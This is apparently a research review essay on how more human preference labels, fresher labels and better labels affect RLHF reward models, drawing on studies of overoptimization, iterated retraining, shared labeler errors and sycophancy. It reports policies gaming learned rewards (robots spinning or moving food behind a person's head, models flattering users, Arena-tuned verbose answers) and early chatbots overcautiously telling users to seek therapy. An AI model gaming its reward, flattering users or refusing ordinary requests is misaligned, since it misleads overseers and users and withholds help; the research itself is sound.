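Differences in taste may explain the most surprising result in *WorldPM*. Besides the comparisons above, Wang and colleagues trained models of 1.5B to 72B on 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and treated the answer with more net votes as the better one. They then measured how well the models predicted three kinds of label:

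- On adversarial tests, where the worse response contains a planted error or misses the question, predictions improved steadily with more data at every model size.
- On objective tests, where one answer is verifiably correct, the 72B model improved consistently with more data. The 7B model improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the 1.5B model improved on none.
- On subjective tests, where people or GPT-4 chose the answer they liked better, more data did not help at any size, and sometimes hurt.

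Wang and colleagues suspect that StackExchange voters and the test labelers prefer different kinds of answers. As training went on, their models relied less on length and formatting, while some of the test labels favored long, heavily formatted answers. When they corrected for this, the 72B model did better than the 7B model on most of the subjective tests. More data still didn't help, and they leave the reason as an open question.

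This is consistent with the steady gains in the two earlier studies, where the training and test labels came from the same pool of people, so new labels brought the model closer to the people who would judge it. In *WorldPM*, new labels brought the model closer to people other than its judges. The 63% agreement that Bai and colleagues measured between Anthropic's researchers and the hired labelers may partly reflect a similar difference between the two groups. Errors that nearly all labelers share don't show up as disagreement.

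### Careful labels against numerous ones

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, tested how much more careful labeling improves a reward model. They started from a model that averaged 71.0 on several benchmarks and had the same annotators label new pairs in three ways. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, retraining raised the score by 0.4 points. When they also saw notes on the task and a guideline written for that pair, it rose by 1.1. When they also followed a strict protocol, with a search engine for factual claims and software to run code, it rose by 3.2.

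The annotators labeled a different set of pairs each time, and the sets could differ in value by up to 0.6 points, which may account for the entire gain of 0.4. The gain of 3.2 is too large to explain this way. It also fits what the benchmarks measure, since many of their questions have verifiable answers that a hurried reader gets wrong. Checking facts narrows the label–intent gap as well.

In the same project, adding 12 million uncurated public pairs gave no improvement over the starting model. More data did help after language models and reward models, guided by human labels, had filtered and corrected such pairs. About 290,000 curated pairs were enough for an 8B model to beat the best earlier open model, which had 70B parameters. Adding many of the rejected pairs to the training data with their labels reversed raised the final 8B model's average score from 85.8 to 88.6.

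Reversing labels helps only if most of them were wrong, at least by the standard of the benchmarks, so the rejected labels seem to have been wrong in a consistent direction. This is compatible with the finding that randomly flipping 30% of labels does little harm, because random flips cancel out. The 12 million pairs excluded those with original human labels, so the result is strong evidence against adding other people's machine-made labels, but weaker evidence about hiring more people to label.

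### What a label costs, and training without labels

Published prices for one human comparison range from well under a dollar to several dollars. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) reports a cost of $1,000 for 2,000 comparisons and 4,000 ratings of single responses, or about 17 cents per judgment. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimates $0.67 for a human comparison, excluding the cost of training labelers, and $0.06 for a label from GPT-4. The human estimate is based on a commercial rate of 11 cents per 50 words. *HRLAIF* (2024) gives 6.3 yuan, a little under a dollar, for three people to judge one pair. Lambert puts the 2026 price at about a dollar or more, and sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while an AI label costs less than a cent.

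At one dollar per label and the rate from the summarization experiment, the next 1.1 points beyond 64,000 labels would cost $64,000, and five points would cost about $1.4 million. These sums are small for a large developer, but each further point almost doubles the cost.

Cheaper signals can replace some human labels. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) studied preference pretraining, which was meant to reduce the number of human labels needed afterwards. In *WorldPM*, pretraining on forum votes raised a 7B model's accuracy on Chatbot Arena votes by 1.6 points when the model was then trained on 7,000 comparisons, and by 0.6 points when it was trained on 800,000. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) let a reward model label most of its own training data. It claims performance comparable to full human labeling with 15% of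 the human labels, at about 10 cents per example.

Two papers from 2026 remove human labels almost entirely. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), an automatic method labeled 4,000 examples, a reward model trained on these labeled the rest, and a final model was trained on the whole set. The final model reached 71.3% to 75.4% accuracy on moral judgments, close to the accuracy of a model trained on human labels. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) does the same for models that score each step of reasoning, and reports results competitive with training on expert labels.

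In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) relied even less on human labels. They left a pretrained image-and-text model unchanged and trained only a few thousand new parameters to score an image's real caption above an altered one. They used human labels only to choose which of the model's layers to read from. Their 32B version matched or beat GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model, on three benchmarks.

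If so few labels are enough, pretrained models probably already contain much of what human comparisons teach, and the first labels mainly identify it, which would help explain why later labels add so little. These methods are also limited because a model that supplies its own labels has nothing to correct the mistakes it makes consistently.

### What the last few points may be worth

More labels may still be helping after the accuracy curve flattens, because average accuracy can barely change while the model's scores for the unusual responses that optimization finds change completely.

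Suppose 0.5% of a policy's responses to each prompt cite an invented source, and labelers always reject them. One reward model scores these responses above all others. A second scores them below all others and is otherwise identical. About 1% of random pairs contain exactly one such response, so the two models' accuracy on random pairs differs by about one percentage point, say 75% against 76%. When the first model picks the highest-scoring of 100 responses, its pick cites an invented source 39% of the time, and with 1,000 responses this rises to 99%. The second model practically never picks such a response.

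There is some evidence that real data sets work this way. Early in training, Wang and colleagues' models were right on 82% of pairs in which voters preferred the longer answer, but on only 57% of pairs in which voters preferred the shorter one. With more data, the first figure stayed about the same and the second slowly rose. A policy can easily exploit length, so this improvement would matter more under optimization than its effect on average accuracy suggests. The steady gains on adversarial tests are also evidence of this pattern.

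Bai and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They split their data in half, trained one preference model on each half, and optimized a policy against the first model. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples, after which the first model scored the policy's responses higher than the second did. Both models learned from the same pool of labelers, so the gap must come from what each half of the data happened to contain, not from a shared bias. More labels should reduce this kind of error. Larger preference models were also more robust in this test.

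But the next point of accuracy may come from near-ties, where either choice would have been fine, or from a closer fit to the labelers' quirks, rather than from better judgment of dangerous responses. Two of Li and colleagues' reward models, trained on separate halves of the same data, tied on the benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at judging hallucinations. Overall accuracy could also rise while the model gets worse at judging the responses that matter.

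Collecting more ordinary labels is also an inefficient way to improve a reward model's accuracy on high-scoring responses. Bai and colleagues found that accuracy falls when both responses in a pair score highly. They give three reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, their scores are closer together, and the data contain few of them. More labels address only the shortage of examples, and labeling an optimized policy's outputs should address it faster than labeling random responses.

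## Why can a reward model with high test accuracy still fail, and does fresh data repair it?

A reward model can get almost every held-out comparison right and still train a terrible policy. The held-out comparisons come from the same source as the training data, while optimization pushes the policy toward behavior that this source hardly contains. These failures don't produce the gap between training and test accuracy that reveals overfitting, so the usual check misses them. Labeling the optimized policy's outputs and retraining repairs much of the damage when the labels are right. This works mainly because the new labels cover different behavior. However, some overoptimization remained in the longest-running experiments.

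### Three simulated robots

The clearest demonstration comes from robotics. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models for three simulated tasks. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot arm brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm. The experimenters used each task's known true reward to label every comparison between recorded runs correctly.

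They produced runs of varying quality by making an expert policy act at random on anywhere from none to all of its steps. They recorded 324 runs per task and compared all 52,326 pairs. A small neural network learned a reward from these comparisons, and they optimized a new policy against that reward. They also trained a policy directly on the true reward.

In Reacher, the learned reward scored the better run higher in 96.6% of test pairs and 95.4% of training pairs. Yet the policy trained on it succeeded in 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for the policy trained on the true reward.

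A weak optimizer could also have produced a bad policy, so the experimenters scored the failing and successful policies with the learned reward. In Reacher, the failing policy averaged 45.0 and the successful one 3.4. The learned reward was also higher for the worse policy in the other two tasks. The failures therefore came from the learned reward rather than from weak optimization.

The failing Reacher policy folds its arm and spins. The true reward depends only on the tip's distance from the target and the force the joints apply. In the recorded runs, faster joint movement was correlated with slightly higher reward, so the network learned a small bonus for speed. The bonus hardly mattered among ordinary runs, but the optimizer could raise the speed far beyond anything in the data, until the bonus outweighed the rest of the learned reward.

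The Feeding robot failed because its learned reward was wrong for positions behind the mouth. Let $s$ be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimeters, with negative values behind it. The true reward for position is $-|s|$, which is highest at the mouth. In almost all the recorded runs, the spoon approached from the front, where $-|s|$ equals $-s$, and the network learned something close to $-s$. At 20 centimeters behind the mouth, the true reward is −20 but the learned reward is about +20, so the robot gets a higher learned reward for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head than for feeding them.

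A rule this bad can still pass a test. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of recorded positions are behind the mouth and that distances vary in the same way on both sides. The signed rule is always right when both positions in a pair are in front. It is right half the time when one is behind, and always wrong when both are. Its accuracy is

$$0.98^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(2 \times 0.98 \times 0.02) = 0.98.$$

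Test accuracy weights each of the reward model's mistakes by how often that situation occurs in the data. But an optimizer searches for whatever the model scores highest, even if it rarely appears in the data.

### More comparisons and larger networks

Tien and colleagues repeated the experiment with smaller data sets. The table shows the optimized policy's success rate, with the reward model's test accuracy in brackets.

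| Task | 780 comparisons | 7,140 comparisons | 52,326 comparisons | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 4% (93.9%) | 5% (96.2%) | 10% (96.6%) | 83% |
| Feeding | 6% (89.1%) | 44% (96.0%) | 60% (97.6%) | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 0% (86.9%) | 0.3% (91.8%) | 1.3% (92.8%) | 97% |

They conclude that the learned rewards perform very badly whatever the amount of data. This is accurate for Reacher and Itch Scratching. In Reacher, the average true reward fell from −13.3 with the smallest data set to −42.7 with the largest. But the conclusion understates the improvement in Feeding, where more data raised success from 6% to 60%. More data also helped in Half Cheetah, a simpler task whose true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed. There the learned reward scored the worse policy higher only with the smallest data set.

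The largest data set is also a weaker test of scale than its 52,326 comparisons suggest. The experimenters compared every pair of runs, so going from 780 comparisons to 52,326 took 67 times as many labels but only eight times as many runs. Most of the extra labels rank behavior the reward model had already seen.

Larger networks did not reliably help either. Success rose steadily with network size only in Feeding with the largest data set. In Reacher with the same amount of data, success rose at first, then fell below that of the smallest network. With the smallest data set, larger networks tended to do worse, as expected from ordinary overfitting.

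The extra capacity seems to have improved the reward model only where it had labels. The experimenters used EPIC, which measures how far apart two reward functions are over a chosen set of situations. On the labeled training situations, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one (0.210 against 0.233). On the situations that the optimized policies reached, it was farther away (0.707 against 0.598).

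The robot experiments used tiny networks trained from scratch on each task. Reward models for language start from pretrained models, which already encode a good deal about text absent from the preference data, and in the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, larger reward models were steadily more robust. The robot results are therefore weak evidence that size will not help a language reward model, but much better evidence that high test accuracy does not guarantee a usable reward.

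### Noise, missing inputs and a rule the network couldn't find

Random labeling mistakes can harm a policy more than they harm a reward model's accuracy. Tien and colleagues simulated labelers who err more often when two runs are close in quality, give too much weight to the end of a run, skip pairs in which both runs are bad, or mislabel one pair in ten. The reward models' test accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. Some models with 99.5% validation accuracy produced worse policies than models that were trained on less data and had 98.5% accuracy.

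In one of these comparisons, adding data made the policy worse even though the share of wrong labels stayed just under 3%. This qualifies the earlier finding that randomly flipping 30% of labels does not significantly reduce a language reward model's accuracy, because accuracy may be the wrong measure.

A reward model also fails if it lacks the inputs that the labels depend on. In Feeding, the experimenters hid the inputs that record where the food goes from the reward model, and success dropped from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. (The 97% is well above the 60% in the table, perhaps because the network was larger, since Feeding with the most data is the case where size helped.) A policy trained on the true reward reached 99% without those inputs, so the task was still learnable.

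This is a form of capacity error, but making the network larger does nothing for it. The developer has to supply the missing input.

Itch Scratching was harder still. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact, and doesn't press too hard. The reward model received all the inputs needed to tell whether a scratch counted. The experimenters tried more data, larger networks, perfect labels and removing irrelevant inputs, but none produced a policy that could scratch. Performance improved drastically when they added an input that recorded whether a scratch had just happened.

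They suspect that the network learned simple patterns that hold throughout a run, and so never learned a rule combining several conditions. If so, the labels contained enough information to learn the rule, but training didn't find it. A larger pretrained model might well find such a rule by itself. Still, neither more data nor a larger reward model worked here, within the range they tried.

### What a low average error can guarantee

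A reward model with a low average error can still be very wrong about a rare kind of response. If the model's average error on the labeled data is $\varepsilon$, and one kind of response makes up a fraction $m$ of that data, the error on that kind could be as large as $\varepsilon/m$. For example, with an average error of 0.001, the model could be wrong by 1,000 points about a kind of response that appears once in a million.

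If every possible response has a share of at least $m$, no error exceeds $\varepsilon/m$. The response with the highest learned score then falls short of the truly best one by at most $2\varepsilon/m$, because the learned score of each can be off by up to $\varepsilon/m$. This shortfall is called regret.

Fluri and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, prove that in reinforcement learning generally, a low enough expected error guarantees low regret if the data cover every situation. But for any fixed error, however small, some realistic data distributions allow a reward model with that error to produce a policy with high regret. This can happen when some bad policy keeps almost entirely to behavior that the data rarely contain. Similar problems remain when training includes a penalty for moving away from a reference policy.

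The theorem shows that a reward model with low error could be disastrous in the worst case, but not that training is likely to produce such a model. It also doesn't rule out fixing the problem with more data, as with overfitting, because more data can push the error below any fixed level. But the error has to be small relative to the probability of the rarest behavior an optimizer might exploit, which can be extremely low for a language model.

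### Shortcuts in language reward models

Something similar happens when reward models score text. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, divide a response's features into those people want and shortcuts such as length, tone and agreement with the user. If the preferred responses in the training data mostly agree with the user, a reward model can predict the labels by rewarding agreement. A test set from the same source contains the same pattern, so the model scores well on it but fails on comparisons where the better response disagrees with the user. Higher accuracy also went with worse policies for the judges that wrote out their reasoning before grading stories.

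Ye and colleagues change the training objective instead of collecting more labels. They add terms that penalize the reward model when its scores vary with a listed shortcut. They report that the reward model is more accurate on unfamiliar data and that the resulting policies depend less on shortcuts.

But a developer has to identify the shortcuts first, and some involve features that matter. In the robot experiments, removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved Reacher but not Feeding. The Feeding reward should depend on the distance between spoon and mouth, but the network extrapolated that relationship incorrectly beyond the training data. Response length is often relevant too, and a reward model can make the same mistake with it.

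### The case for fresh labels

Supporters of the overfitting view can reasonably reply that if a policy finds behavior that the reward model misjudges, a developer can label that behavior and retrain. A few comparisons between feeding a person and waving a spoon behind their head should remove that error. The new policy may find another error, but the developer can repeat the process.

Gao and colleagues estimated how much such repetition should help. Their formula for the gold reward after reinforcement learning is $R = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Suppose a developer covers the same total distance in $k$ rounds of length $d/k$ and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each one. If every round follows the same formula from its own starting point, one round adds

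$$\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta\log\frac{d}{k}\right).$$

Adding up $k$ such rounds gives

$$R = d\left(\alpha - \beta\log d + \beta\log k\right),$$

which is $\beta d\log k$ more than a single round.

The estimate assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round and that the distances $d$ add up across rounds. The second assumption is plausible because $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the number of training steps in the unpenalized runs.

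With the invented values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, a single round that goes to $d = 10$ ends with a gold reward of −1.5, worse than the starting policy. Four rounds covering the same distance end at 5.4. The peak also moves. Setting the slope of the new formula to zero puts it at

$$d = k\exp\left(\frac{\alpha}{\beta} - 1\right),$$

so $k$ rounds multiply both the distance to the peak and its height by $k$.

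If every round uses the same number of labels, the best achievable gold reward would then grow in proportion to the total number of labels, and the peak would recede quickly. Aouad and colleagues found much slower growth, at a rate of $\sqrt{\log M}$, when all the labels came from the starting policy.

Gao and colleagues point out that the formula can't hold for every number of rounds. When $k$ equals $d$, each round covers a distance of 1 and the formula gives $R = \alpha d$, the reward with no overoptimization. With more rounds, it would predict an even higher reward, which makes no sense.

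Repetition also leaves the $\alpha$ term unchanged, because $k$ rounds that each contribute $\alpha d/k$ add up to $\alpha d$. They interpret the shortfall of $\alpha$ below the proxy's own rate of growth as a measure of regressional error, the part of each gain that is only noise. New labels of the same number and quality bring new noise of the same size. A developer who also keeps the old labels should do somewhat better, since the reward model then learns from a growing data set. But $\alpha$ then isn't constant, so the formula no longer applies exactly.

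### Fresh labels from people

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic were already collecting labels this way. They updated their reward models and policies roughly once a week and had crowdworkers compare responses from the newest policies. They added these comparisons to the old ones and trained new models on the mixture. Reinforcement learning makes a policy's responses more alike, so they gave the crowdworkers several versions of the policy at once to keep the data varied.

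A controlled test of two 52B policies gives the best evidence that the source of the labels matters as well as their number. The first policy learned from about 44,000 comparisons of responses from early models. The second learned from a data set of the same size, split equally among comparisons of responses from the early models, comparisons of responses that an early reward model had selected as the best of several, and comparisons of responses from policies that were updated weekly. All other settings were the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. The test covers only helpfulness and one pair of training runs, and it can't detect errors that the crowdworkers shared.

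Fresh labels can make a reward model look worse because they compare better responses, which are harder to tell apart. The final model agreed with the labelers on 74% of held-out comparisons from the early models, 70% of those from selected responses and 67% of those from the updated policies. A developer who judged each batch of data by the model's accuracy on it would discard the comparisons from the updated policies, which are the most useful.

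The same project also had a coverage gap that more labels collected the same way would not have closed. To find weaknesses, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke harmful replies and pick the more harmful reply in each pair. The resulting data contained many examples of what to avoid and almost none of a good answer to a harmful request. Early policies learned to give the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users to seek therapy whenever they expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues proposed asking crowdworkers to choose the best response instead.

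Even with weekly updates, crowdworkers' ratings of the policies during training did not match the reward model's predictions. The shift in the policy's outputs explained a significant part of the mismatch.

### Four rounds with a gold model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated rounds of RLHF with labels that are correct by construction. A 7B gold model labeled responses from a 410M policy, and the proxy reward models had 70M parameters. At the start of each round, the latest policy responded to 1,000 instructions, which gave 1,000 new comparisons. They then trained a new proxy and optimized the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds and repeated almost every configuration eight times.

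In the first round, the gold score collapsed at a KL divergence of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL, and the gap between proxy and gold scores narrowed. This held whether the proxy was trained on all the labels so far, a sample of them, or only the newest thousand. Training on all the labels worked best, especially between 50 and 200 nats.

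When the proxy was trained on only the newest thousand comparisons, it had no more labels in the fourth round than in the first, so the improvement must come from where the labels were collected. Keeping all 4,000 worked better still, which shows that quantity matters too. Wolf and colleagues did not train a proxy on 4,000 comparisons from the starting policy alone, which they would have needed to measure the two effects separately. A thousand comparisons is also very few, so the first round was probably worse than a real developer's would be, which makes the gains from repetition look larger.

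The gains became small after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under all the methods tested. The problem is slightly worse than the average scores suggest. In every round, including the last, the full distributions of proxy and gold scores moved closer at first and then apart again at high KL. These results conflict with the assumption that every round is as productive as the first, but they are weak evidence about a long series of rounds, because four rounds of a thousand labels are very little data.

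No theorem guarantees that retraining on fresh data will repair the reward model. Wolf and colleagues discuss a 2020 result on models whose predictions change the data they later receive. It shows that repeated retraining converges quickly to a stable model if, among other conditions, a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. In RLHF, a small change in the reward can lead to a very different policy, so the guarantee doesn't apply. Retraining might still converge, but it could also keep replacing one exploitable error with another.

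### When retraining fails

The results depended heavily on which policy each round started from. Wolf and colleagues got the most reliable results by restarting from the original policy each time and optimizing it against the improved proxy. When they instead continued from the latest policy, it overoptimized again in the second round and did not recover, and its average gold score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round. By then the policy's outputs were so uniform that selecting among them with a better reward could do little. Starting from a blend of the old and new policies produced steady improvement but did not catch up with restarting from the original.

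This is probably relevant to the most discouraging result in the robot experiments, which came when Tien and colleagues also tried fresh labels. They took ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with each other and with the recorded runs, added the new labels to the data, and updated the reward model and the policy. After 50 repetitions, the policy still performed poorly even though test error remained very low.

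The 50 failed rounds are weaker evidence against the overfitting view's reply than they first appear. The experimenters kept adjusting the same reward model and policy without ever restarting either, which is close to the method that failed in the later study. Each round also added only ten runs and a short burst of training, and the experimenters call the experiment preliminary. It shows that fresh labels alone may not be enough, but not that a better procedure would fail.

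Newer results with language models are mixed. Asghari and colleagues needed less than a tenth of the usual labels, partly because they labeled responses from the current policy. But retraining on known bad behaviors did not stop overoptimization in Baldo and colleagues' counseling chatbot.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* argues that policies and the models that judge them often end up with the same blind spots when they are trained in alternation. This could happen if the people or models supplying the labels never notice a flaw, because no round of labeling will then correct it. Experiments with gold models can't test this idea.

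### A shortage of data or of the right data

Formally, a coverage gap is a shortage of data. The starting policy gives some probability to practically every response, so unlimited comparisons of its outputs would eventually include the ones that an optimizer finds. In practice, this can take far too many comparisons. If the starting policy writes some kind of response once in $N$ attempts, a policy that writes nothing else can be only $\log N$ nats away. At 10 nats, a policy could consist entirely of responses that the starting policy writes once in 22,000 attempts, and at 20 nats, once in 485 million.

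A data set of 100,000 comparisons contains 200,000 responses and would include about nine of the first kind and almost certainly none of the second. A developer who labeled the optimized policy's outputs would see only responses of these kinds. Some runs by Wolf and colleagues went past 200 nats, where ordinary sampling from the starting policy may never produce the responses the optimized policy writes.

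A good reward model doesn't need examples of everything, because it can extrapolate, and pretrained models often extrapolate well. But the number of ordinary labels is a poor guide to how well it will extrapolate. More labels do fix a coverage gap, as the overfitting view predicts, but only if they cover the cases the existing labels miss. The hidden food and the unlearned scratching rule are different problems, because even the right labels would not have helped without a better input.

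Closing a coverage gap also requires knowing which responses need labels, whereas reducing sampling error doesn't. The developer has to run the optimizer to find those responses, and then do it again because the next policy will write different ones. The last policy has always been optimized against a reward model that wasn't trained on its outputs, so somebody still has to check a sample of them before release.

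## Do more labels help when the labelers are wrong in the same direction?

When most labelers make the same mistake, more labels only help the reward model copy it more precisely. There is good evidence that people approve persuasive wrong answers, and that optimization can make such answers more persuasive. The evidence that labelers simply like agreement is weaker and varies with who does the labeling. Changing how people judge responses, or checking the responses in some other way, can help.

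Gao and colleagues say their experiments leave out this gap between labels and intent. One cause they mention is that labelers choose options that only appear to match their intent. They give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Fresh labels repaired much of the damage in experiments with correct labels, but they wouldn't help here, because people who mistook the fake grasp for a real one would approve it again.

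### Why shared mistakes survive averaging

Suppose each labeler picks the better of two responses 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority of five labelers is right 68% of the time, and the majority of 101 is right 98% of the time. Now suppose the worse response contains a persuasive falsehood, so each labeler picks the better one only 40% of the time. The majority of five is then right 32% of the time, and the majority of 101 only 2%.

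A reward model trained on this second pair learns to score the false response higher. With $\beta = 1$ in the Bradley–Terry formula, its lead over the other response settles at $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41 points, and adding more labels does not remove it.

Average accuracy can hide the problem. Suppose labelers are right 80% of the time on ordinary pairs, but only 40% of the time on the 5% of pairs that contain a persuasive falsehood. A single label is right 78% of the time overall. With enough labels per pair, the majority is right on almost all the ordinary pairs, so overall accuracy rises to about 95%. But on the pairs with a falsehood, the majority prefers the falsehood almost every time, whereas a single labeler prefers it 60% of the time.

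### When a method can filter out wrong labels

Statistical methods can remove some wrong labels. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024) give each comparison a correction, a number that shifts the labeler's choice away from what the true rewards would predict. They fit the rewards and corrections together and penalize nonzero corrections, so a label counts as wrong only if it clashes strongly with the rest of the data.

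They prove that this recovers the true reward if the number of wrong labels $s$ grows more slowly than the total number $n$. In a simplified setting with $m$ combinations of prompt and response, the squared error of the learned reward, measured on the labeled pairs, is at most

$$C\left(\frac{4s}{n} + \frac{C_0\,m}{n}\right),$$

where $C$ and $C_0$ are constants. The second term is ordinary sampling error. The first is the cost of the wrong labels. If $s$ grows like $\sqrt{n}$, there are 100 wrong labels among 10,000 and 1,000 among a million, so $4s/n$ falls from 0.04 to 0.004. If 5% of labels are always wrong, $4s/n$ stays at 0.2 however large the data set becomes.

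A developer should expect the share of wrong labels to stay constant as the dataset grows, because ten times as many labels from the same people usually contain ten times as many mistakes. But a constant share doesn't by itself prove that recovery fails, since the theorem gives only an upper limit on the error. Random flips also affect a constant share of labels, and Im and Li showed that enough data can overcome them when good and bad responses are well separated.

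Mistakes in one direction are harder to overcome. Suppose flattery has no value, but it shifts labelers' choices by an amount $b$ toward the flattering response in any pair that has one. Now suppose instead that flattery is worth $b$ and the labelers make no systematic mistake. Both cases give every possible label the same probability, so no number of labels can distinguish them. The method of Bukharin and colleagues would favor the second explanation, and so count flattery as a merit, because that explanation needs no corrections and incurs no penalty.

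A shared mistake is easier to catch if it conflicts with other labels. In one set of simulated robot tasks, Bukharin and colleagues generated labels that gave too much weight to the end of each run, and their method still produced better policies than standard training did. The mistakes probably didn't fit any simple reward, so some of them stood out. A consistent preference for flattery or longer answers would be harder to catch because a simple reward can fit it very well.

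### Can behavior reveal what people value?

The flattery case is an example of a more general problem. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward function $R$, which represents what the person values, and a planner $p$, which turns those values into behavior. The planner includes all the person's biases and errors. An observer sees only the behavior $\pi = p(R)$ and wants to know $R$.

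More data can't help an observer who already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. Yet any reward function $R$ is still compatible with that behavior $\pi$, because there is a planner $p$ that ignores $R$ and always produces $\pi$. For example, someone who picks a flattering answer may value flattery, or may value accuracy and be easily swayed.

Scientists usually deal with such ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Three absurd explanations come out about as simple as any can be:

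- The person values nothing and just happens to behave this way.
- The person values exactly the actions they take, and takes them for that reason.
- The person hates exactly the actions they take and always picks the worst option.

For any sensible pair $(p, R)$, the pair $(-p, -R)$ is almost as simple. It describes a person who has the opposite values and acts against them, and it predicts the same behavior. So we can't use simplicity even to tell whether people like or dislike what they choose.

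Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the absurd explanations are simple. They conjecture that a sensible explanation must be more complicated, based on less formal evidence such as the number of known biases and the failure of past attempts to find a simple theory of human rationality.

They also reply to their own argument. People judge one another's mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observing behavior alone. With enough data, a few such assumptions may be sufficient to infer the rest.

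This reply is reasonable, because training any reward model requires assumptions. The Bradley–Terry formula assumes that people choose the better response more often than not and that their mistakes don't consistently favor one kind of response. A developer could replace the second assumption with the modest one that people make choices closer to their real values when they have more time and better evidence.

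Suppose labelers prefer a confident wrong answer 60% of the time after three minutes, but only 20% after an hour with the sources. Under the new assumption, the 40-point difference measures the error in the three-minute labels. Two hundred labels of each kind would be enough to estimate it to within about 9 points, while adding a million more three-minute labels wouldn't reveal it. The result depends on the assumption, and an hour with the sources won't remove every mistake.

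### Do labelers prefer agreement?

The best-studied candidate for a shared mistake is sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF by 23 features, such as which response was more truthful. They measured how well each feature predicted the labelers' choices. All else equal, labelers were more likely to choose a response that matched the user's beliefs, and this was consistently one of the most predictive features. Labelers also favored truthful responses.

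No single feature changed the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. But optimization can turn a slight preference into a consistent one. If labelers would choose the agreeable one of two otherwise equally good answers 56% of the time, a reward model that matches their preferences gives that answer a slightly higher score, and best-of-n then picks it over the other every time.

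To test directly whether more feedback would help, Sharma and colleagues also wrote 266 prompts in which a user states a misconception. They compared persuasive replies that agreed with the user against replies that corrected them. The reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. This overstates the problem, because people may reasonably prefer a fuller answer. When the correction included an explanation, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing reply higher 45% of the time.

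More labels would improve the reward model if people reliably preferred the truth. To test whether they do, Sharma and colleagues showed each pair to five crowdworkers, who had no access to fact-checking tools. The crowdworkers tended to prefer the correction that came with an explanation, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. More labels should therefore help with easy misconceptions, where most people are right, help less with hard ones, and do harm where most people are wrong.

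The experimenters deliberately made this test severe by choosing the most convincing sycophantic reply out of 4,096. In ordinary best-of-n, stronger optimization against the same reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured. Some kinds increased during reinforcement learning, but sycophancy was already present before that stage began, so preference labels can't be its only source.

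*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) weakens the simple story further by pointing out that agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. The paper used a language model to grade how strongly responses in three human preference data sets agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim was valid. The table shows how much more often people preferred the more agreeable response than the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

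| Data set | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, labelers favored agreement mainly when it was appropriate, but Chatbot Arena voters favored it most strongly on invalid moral and interpersonal claims. The figures for each kind of claim may be imprecise because some kinds have little more than a hundred examples.

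The labelers worked under different conditions. Arena voters rate answers to their own questions, HH-RLHF crowdworkers judge as if they had written the requests, and Community Alignment draws annotators from five countries to study diverse values. The data sets also differ in their prompts and responses, so the labelers may not explain the whole difference. Going by these figures, more Arena votes would reinforce agreement with invalid moral claims, while more Community Alignment labels would slightly discourage it.

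Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that even correct labels can teach a reward model to use agreement with the user as a shortcut, if most users in the data set make valid claims. More labels on invalid claims would correct this if the labelers judged those claims accurately. The researchers didn't train any models on the data sets they audited, so their audit doesn't show how much sycophancy each would produce.

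### Length, formatting and a chatbot that pleased its users

People who vote on chatbot answers also favor length and formatting. *Lecture 9* of Lambert's RLHF course reports that average users on Chatbot Arena prefer longer answers, which seem more thorough and trustworthy. When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised second place on Arena for a special version that wrote long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. The released version later ranked far lower. This suggests that style can strongly affect votes, though the two versions may have differed in other ways too. The chatbot benchmarks AlpacaEval and WildBench added corrections for length after developers exploited it.

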